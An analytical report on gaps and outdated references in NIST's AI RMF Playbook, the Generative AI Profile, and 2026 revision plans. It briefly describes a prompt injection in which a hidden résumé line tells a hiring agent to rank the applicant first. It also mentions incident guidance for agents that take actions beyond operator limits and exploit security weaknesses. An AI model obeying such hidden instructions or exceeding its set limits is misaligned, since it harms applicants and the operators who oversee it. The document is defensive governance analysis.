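At the end of August 2026, NIST still promised on the Playbook's front page to update the text about twice a year. But as of July 2026, the latest change in NIST's audit log was from August 2023. At the promised rate, NIST would have released five or six more updates by then. The last logged change to an explanation or suggested action was in March 2023.

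However, the log is incomplete. Govern 4.1, Map 5.1 and Measure 2.7 all cite a 2024 paper on explainable AI, and Govern 4.2 cites a 2024 report by Dotan and colleagues on scoring AI governance. NIST must have edited at least these reading lists after its last log entry. A company that used the log to check whether its copy was current would miss the edits.

### References that newer documents have replaced

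Govern 1.5 covers the monitoring and review of risk management, including plans for responding to incidents. NIST lists only two references there, both its own publications and both out of date. The first is revision 2 of its guide to handling computer security incidents, from 2012. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is revision 3 and replaces it. The second is the 2018 version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST published version 2.0, which revision 3 of the incident guide follows, in 2024. A company with an established incident plan may not be affected much, but one that starts from Govern 1.5's reading list would base its plan on two superseded documents.

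At least 18 of the Playbook's 72 entries, including Govern 1.3, cite SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on the risks banks run when they rely on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that letter on 17 April 2026, so those references are now obsolete.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They advise banks to match their effort to a model's "materiality", which reflects the model's purpose and how much business depends on its output. A bank may need only to identify an immaterial model and watch for changes.

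Much of this fits the Playbook. For example, the regulators still recommend "effective challenge", a practice that NIST describes in Govern 4.1, in which experts question a model's design and have enough standing to force changes. The two differ more on organization. In Govern 2.1, NIST suggests managing testing separately from development. The regulators want reviewers to be sufficiently independent, but they now say that good validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on a bank's organizational structure.

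The biggest difference is that the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI, in a footnote, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A lender looking for help with an AI assistant could follow Govern 1.3 to an obsolete letter, and from there to a replacement that doesn't cover the assistant. The regulators advise banks to rely on their existing risk management and governance practices for such systems.

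### Generative AI and agents in the Playbook

NIST finished the Playbook a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Playbook has little guidance on systems of that kind. The most direct advice is in Map 3.3, where NIST warns that large language models and open-ended chatbots on the public internet have many risks that are hard to map, measure and manage. NIST adds that a chatbot with template answers for a specific task is easier to control. This advice is still sensible, but it is of limited help to a company that has already decided to use a general-purpose model.

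Other entries cover parts of the problem. Map 2.1 includes a documentation question about how an organization marks outputs as coming from AI. In Map 2.3, NIST suggests checking for capabilities that developers didn't plan. In Map 4.1, it recommends an inventory of third-party components, including foundation models. In Manage 3.2, it suggests monitoring pre-trained models and retiring any that exceed the organization's risk tolerance, but its examples of what these models do are image classification, language prediction and entity recognition.

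The entries do not mention AI agents. If the retail chain replaced its scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, searches the web and emails candidates, an applicant could hide a line in a résumé telling the agent to rank that person first, an attack called prompt injection. Measure 2.7, the security entry, lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or data as common concerns. NIST also suggests attacking the system in tests, which could reveal the weakness, but the company would have to think of trying hidden instructions itself. It would also have to decide, without specific advice, which tools the agent may use and which actions need a person's approval.

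### The Generative AI Profile

NIST put its advice on generative AI in a separate document, the Generative AI Profile, which it published on 26 July 2024. A profile applies the AI RMF to one technology, sector or use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for this one, and it remained available after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It covers 12 risks that are specific to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse:

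| Risk in the Profile | What it covers, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or inferences about people |
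| Environmental impacts | The resources that training and running models consume |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | Unequal performance between groups, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI itself, such as prompt injection |
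| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and models that nobody has properly checked |

Each suggested action in the Profile has a code that ties it to a subcategory. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action for Govern 1.3. NIST also lists the risks that each action addresses. The Playbook's actions have no codes, so to record that it had taken one, the retail chain would have to copy out the action's text instead of writing down a code as it could with the Profile.

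The content also differs. The Playbook's entry for Govern 1.3 has a scoring formula but no threshold. Under GV-1.3-002, an organization sets minimum thresholds for a system's performance or assurance and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy. NIST still gives no numbers, but it connects the measurement to a decision. Another of the Profile's actions under Govern 1.3 is to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. If the retail chain had started from the Profile, it would have been prompted to set the limit that it had to invent for its hiring tool.

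NIST cut the Profile's actions from more than 400 in the April 2024 draft to just over 200 in the final version three months later, which must have made the Profile easier to use. But it did not add these actions to the Playbook. The Playbook's Govern, Map and Manage entries don't cite the Profile, so someone who reads only Govern 1.3 there won't learn that NIST has since suggested thresholds.

### Other separate documents

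NIST has continued to put new advice elsewhere. In slides for its outside advisory committee, dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed work on several subjects that the Playbook already covers:

| Subject | Playbook entry | Newer NIST work, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting tests | Measure 2.1 | Draft guidelines on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible |
| Monitoring after deployment | Manage 4.1 | A publication on post-deployment monitoring |
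| Security | Measure 2.7 | Work on a cybersecurity profile for AI, and an outline of security controls for particular uses |
| Documenting data and models | Govern 1.4 | An outline for a proposed standard |

The same slides describe experiments on hijacking AI agents and list guidelines on agent security as upcoming. NIST had asked the public about agent security and received about 400 submissions. Specialists can write and revise a separate document without reopening all 72 Playbook entries, and they can release a draft on a fast-moving subject for comment on its own. But readers have to find the documents and work out which advice takes precedence. A small company that chose the Playbook because it was a single free guide would now need to consult several documents.

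In April 2026 NIST added a concept note, an early outline, for an AI RMF profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The note appears under the AI RMF on *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's main AI topic page, which it has since renamed. A profile for power or water operators could be more specific than the Playbook about the consequences of failure. But NIST is planning the profile while revising the framework it would apply, and if the subcategories change, their links to the profile will have to change too.

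### The revision of the framework

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan. One of its more than 90 recommended federal actions was for NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In the March 2026 slides, NIST quoted this recommendation and listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" under "Looking Ahead".

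In August 2026, NIST said a revised version was in progress and repeated the three requested removals. NIST had posted a notice on the Playbook's front page that it would update the Playbook after revising the framework, but gave no date for either. Some commercial websites had reported a draft "AI RMF 2.0" in April, but NIST did not mention one in its August notices.

Revising the framework first makes sense, since each Playbook entry explains one of the framework's outcomes. But NIST could make many overdue repairs without waiting for the revision, such as replacing the reference to SR 11-7 or deleting a duplicate question.

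### The entries most exposed

Govern 3.1 is the revision's clearest target. It calls for decisions about AI risk to be informed by a team with diversity of "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds". NIST suggests hiring for both demographic diversity and expertise in the field, bringing in outside experts, and working with staff who handle discrimination, accessibility, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The heading of the Govern 3 category also begins with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST removes the category, it will need another place for the advice in its other entry, Govern 3.2, on who oversees AI systems and who operates them.

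Map 1.2 applies the same idea to the team that works out what a system is for and whom it could affect. NIST suggests documenting the team's composition and asks whether the organization recorded the demographics of the people who designed and developed the system. Other entries rely on this one. Under Measure 1.3, an organization evaluates the "demographically diverse internal team established in Map 1.2", and Measure 2.3 and Manage 2.1 have similar suggestions. NIST would have to edit all of them to remove the subject completely.

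Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. NIST suggests choosing indicators for energy use, water use or greenhouse gas emissions, setting a baseline and acceptable levels, and deciding what to do if a system exceeds them. It also suggests weighing a system's performance against its resource use. The phrase "climate change" appears in the entry only once, in the title of a recommended publication. NIST could delete that title and keep everything else if it removes only explicit references to climate change, but the entry will disappear if it removes the subject altogether.

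The word "misinformation" doesn't appear in the Playbook's Govern, Map or Manage entries. NIST covers the subject mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity. The Action Plan's instruction names the framework but not the Profile, so NIST could follow it exactly and still leave its main advice on misinformation in place.

### The case for and against the removals

The White House put the instruction in the plan's section on free speech. It argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI systems, and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth rather than a social agenda. On this view, a federal agency that treats misinformation as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions, even if its guidance is voluntary. A practical argument for narrower guidance is that a company that objects to NIST's position on diversity might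 also ignore its advice on testing and security.

Govern 3.1 also has a legal weakness. It suggests hiring practices "that lead to demographic and domain expertise diversity" but doesn't warn that US law generally forbids employers to choose staff by race or sex, although Govern 1.1 includes a similar warning about algorithms. A company could recruit more widely without breaking the law, but the entry doesn't explain how that differs from choosing staff on those grounds.

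The argument against removing these entries is that they help organizations find faults. In Map 1.2, NIST attributes the benefit of a diverse staff to how the group behaves, not to the presumed beliefs of individual workers. People with different experience are more likely to state their assumptions and notice problems. The retail chain, for instance, might not think to test its application form with a screen reader if nobody on the team has used one.

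Govern 3.1's reading list includes a study by Cowgill and colleagues, who had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores. They found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased code, so the study doesn't support the assumption that hiring a particular person will make a system fairer. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions across groups improved accuracy. This supports using mixed teams to catch mistakes, although averaging predictions is not the same as having people work together.

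The case for deleting Measure 2.12 is weaker. Energy and water cost money and can limit where an operator builds, whatever its views on climate change, so they matter even if emissions seem a question for environmental policy. A company that buys its AI may be unable to measure emissions, but NIST sets no target, and a company can already choose its own acceptable level. Deleting the entry would remove a method of measurement without removing any obligation. A rewrite of Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 could keep the advice on expertise, disability and independent criticism while correcting the advice on hiring.

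### "Super intelligence" and the October 2026 practices

NIST also changed its AI terminology in 2026. Its AI center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March, but appeared in October as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By 30 September, NIST had also renamed its AI topic page "Super intelligence", though the page still called the framework the AI RMF. Searching NIST's website for "AI" alone may now miss some of its newest guidance.

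One example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Some press reports called it a "playbook", but it is separate from the AI RMF Playbook. It has ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover incidents in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set.

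The advice is much more specific than the Playbook's. The agencies suggest giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop it quickly. They also advise organizations to assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, so the retail chain could use some of them. The practices draw on revision 3 of NIST's incident guide, while Govern 1.5 still cites revision 2.
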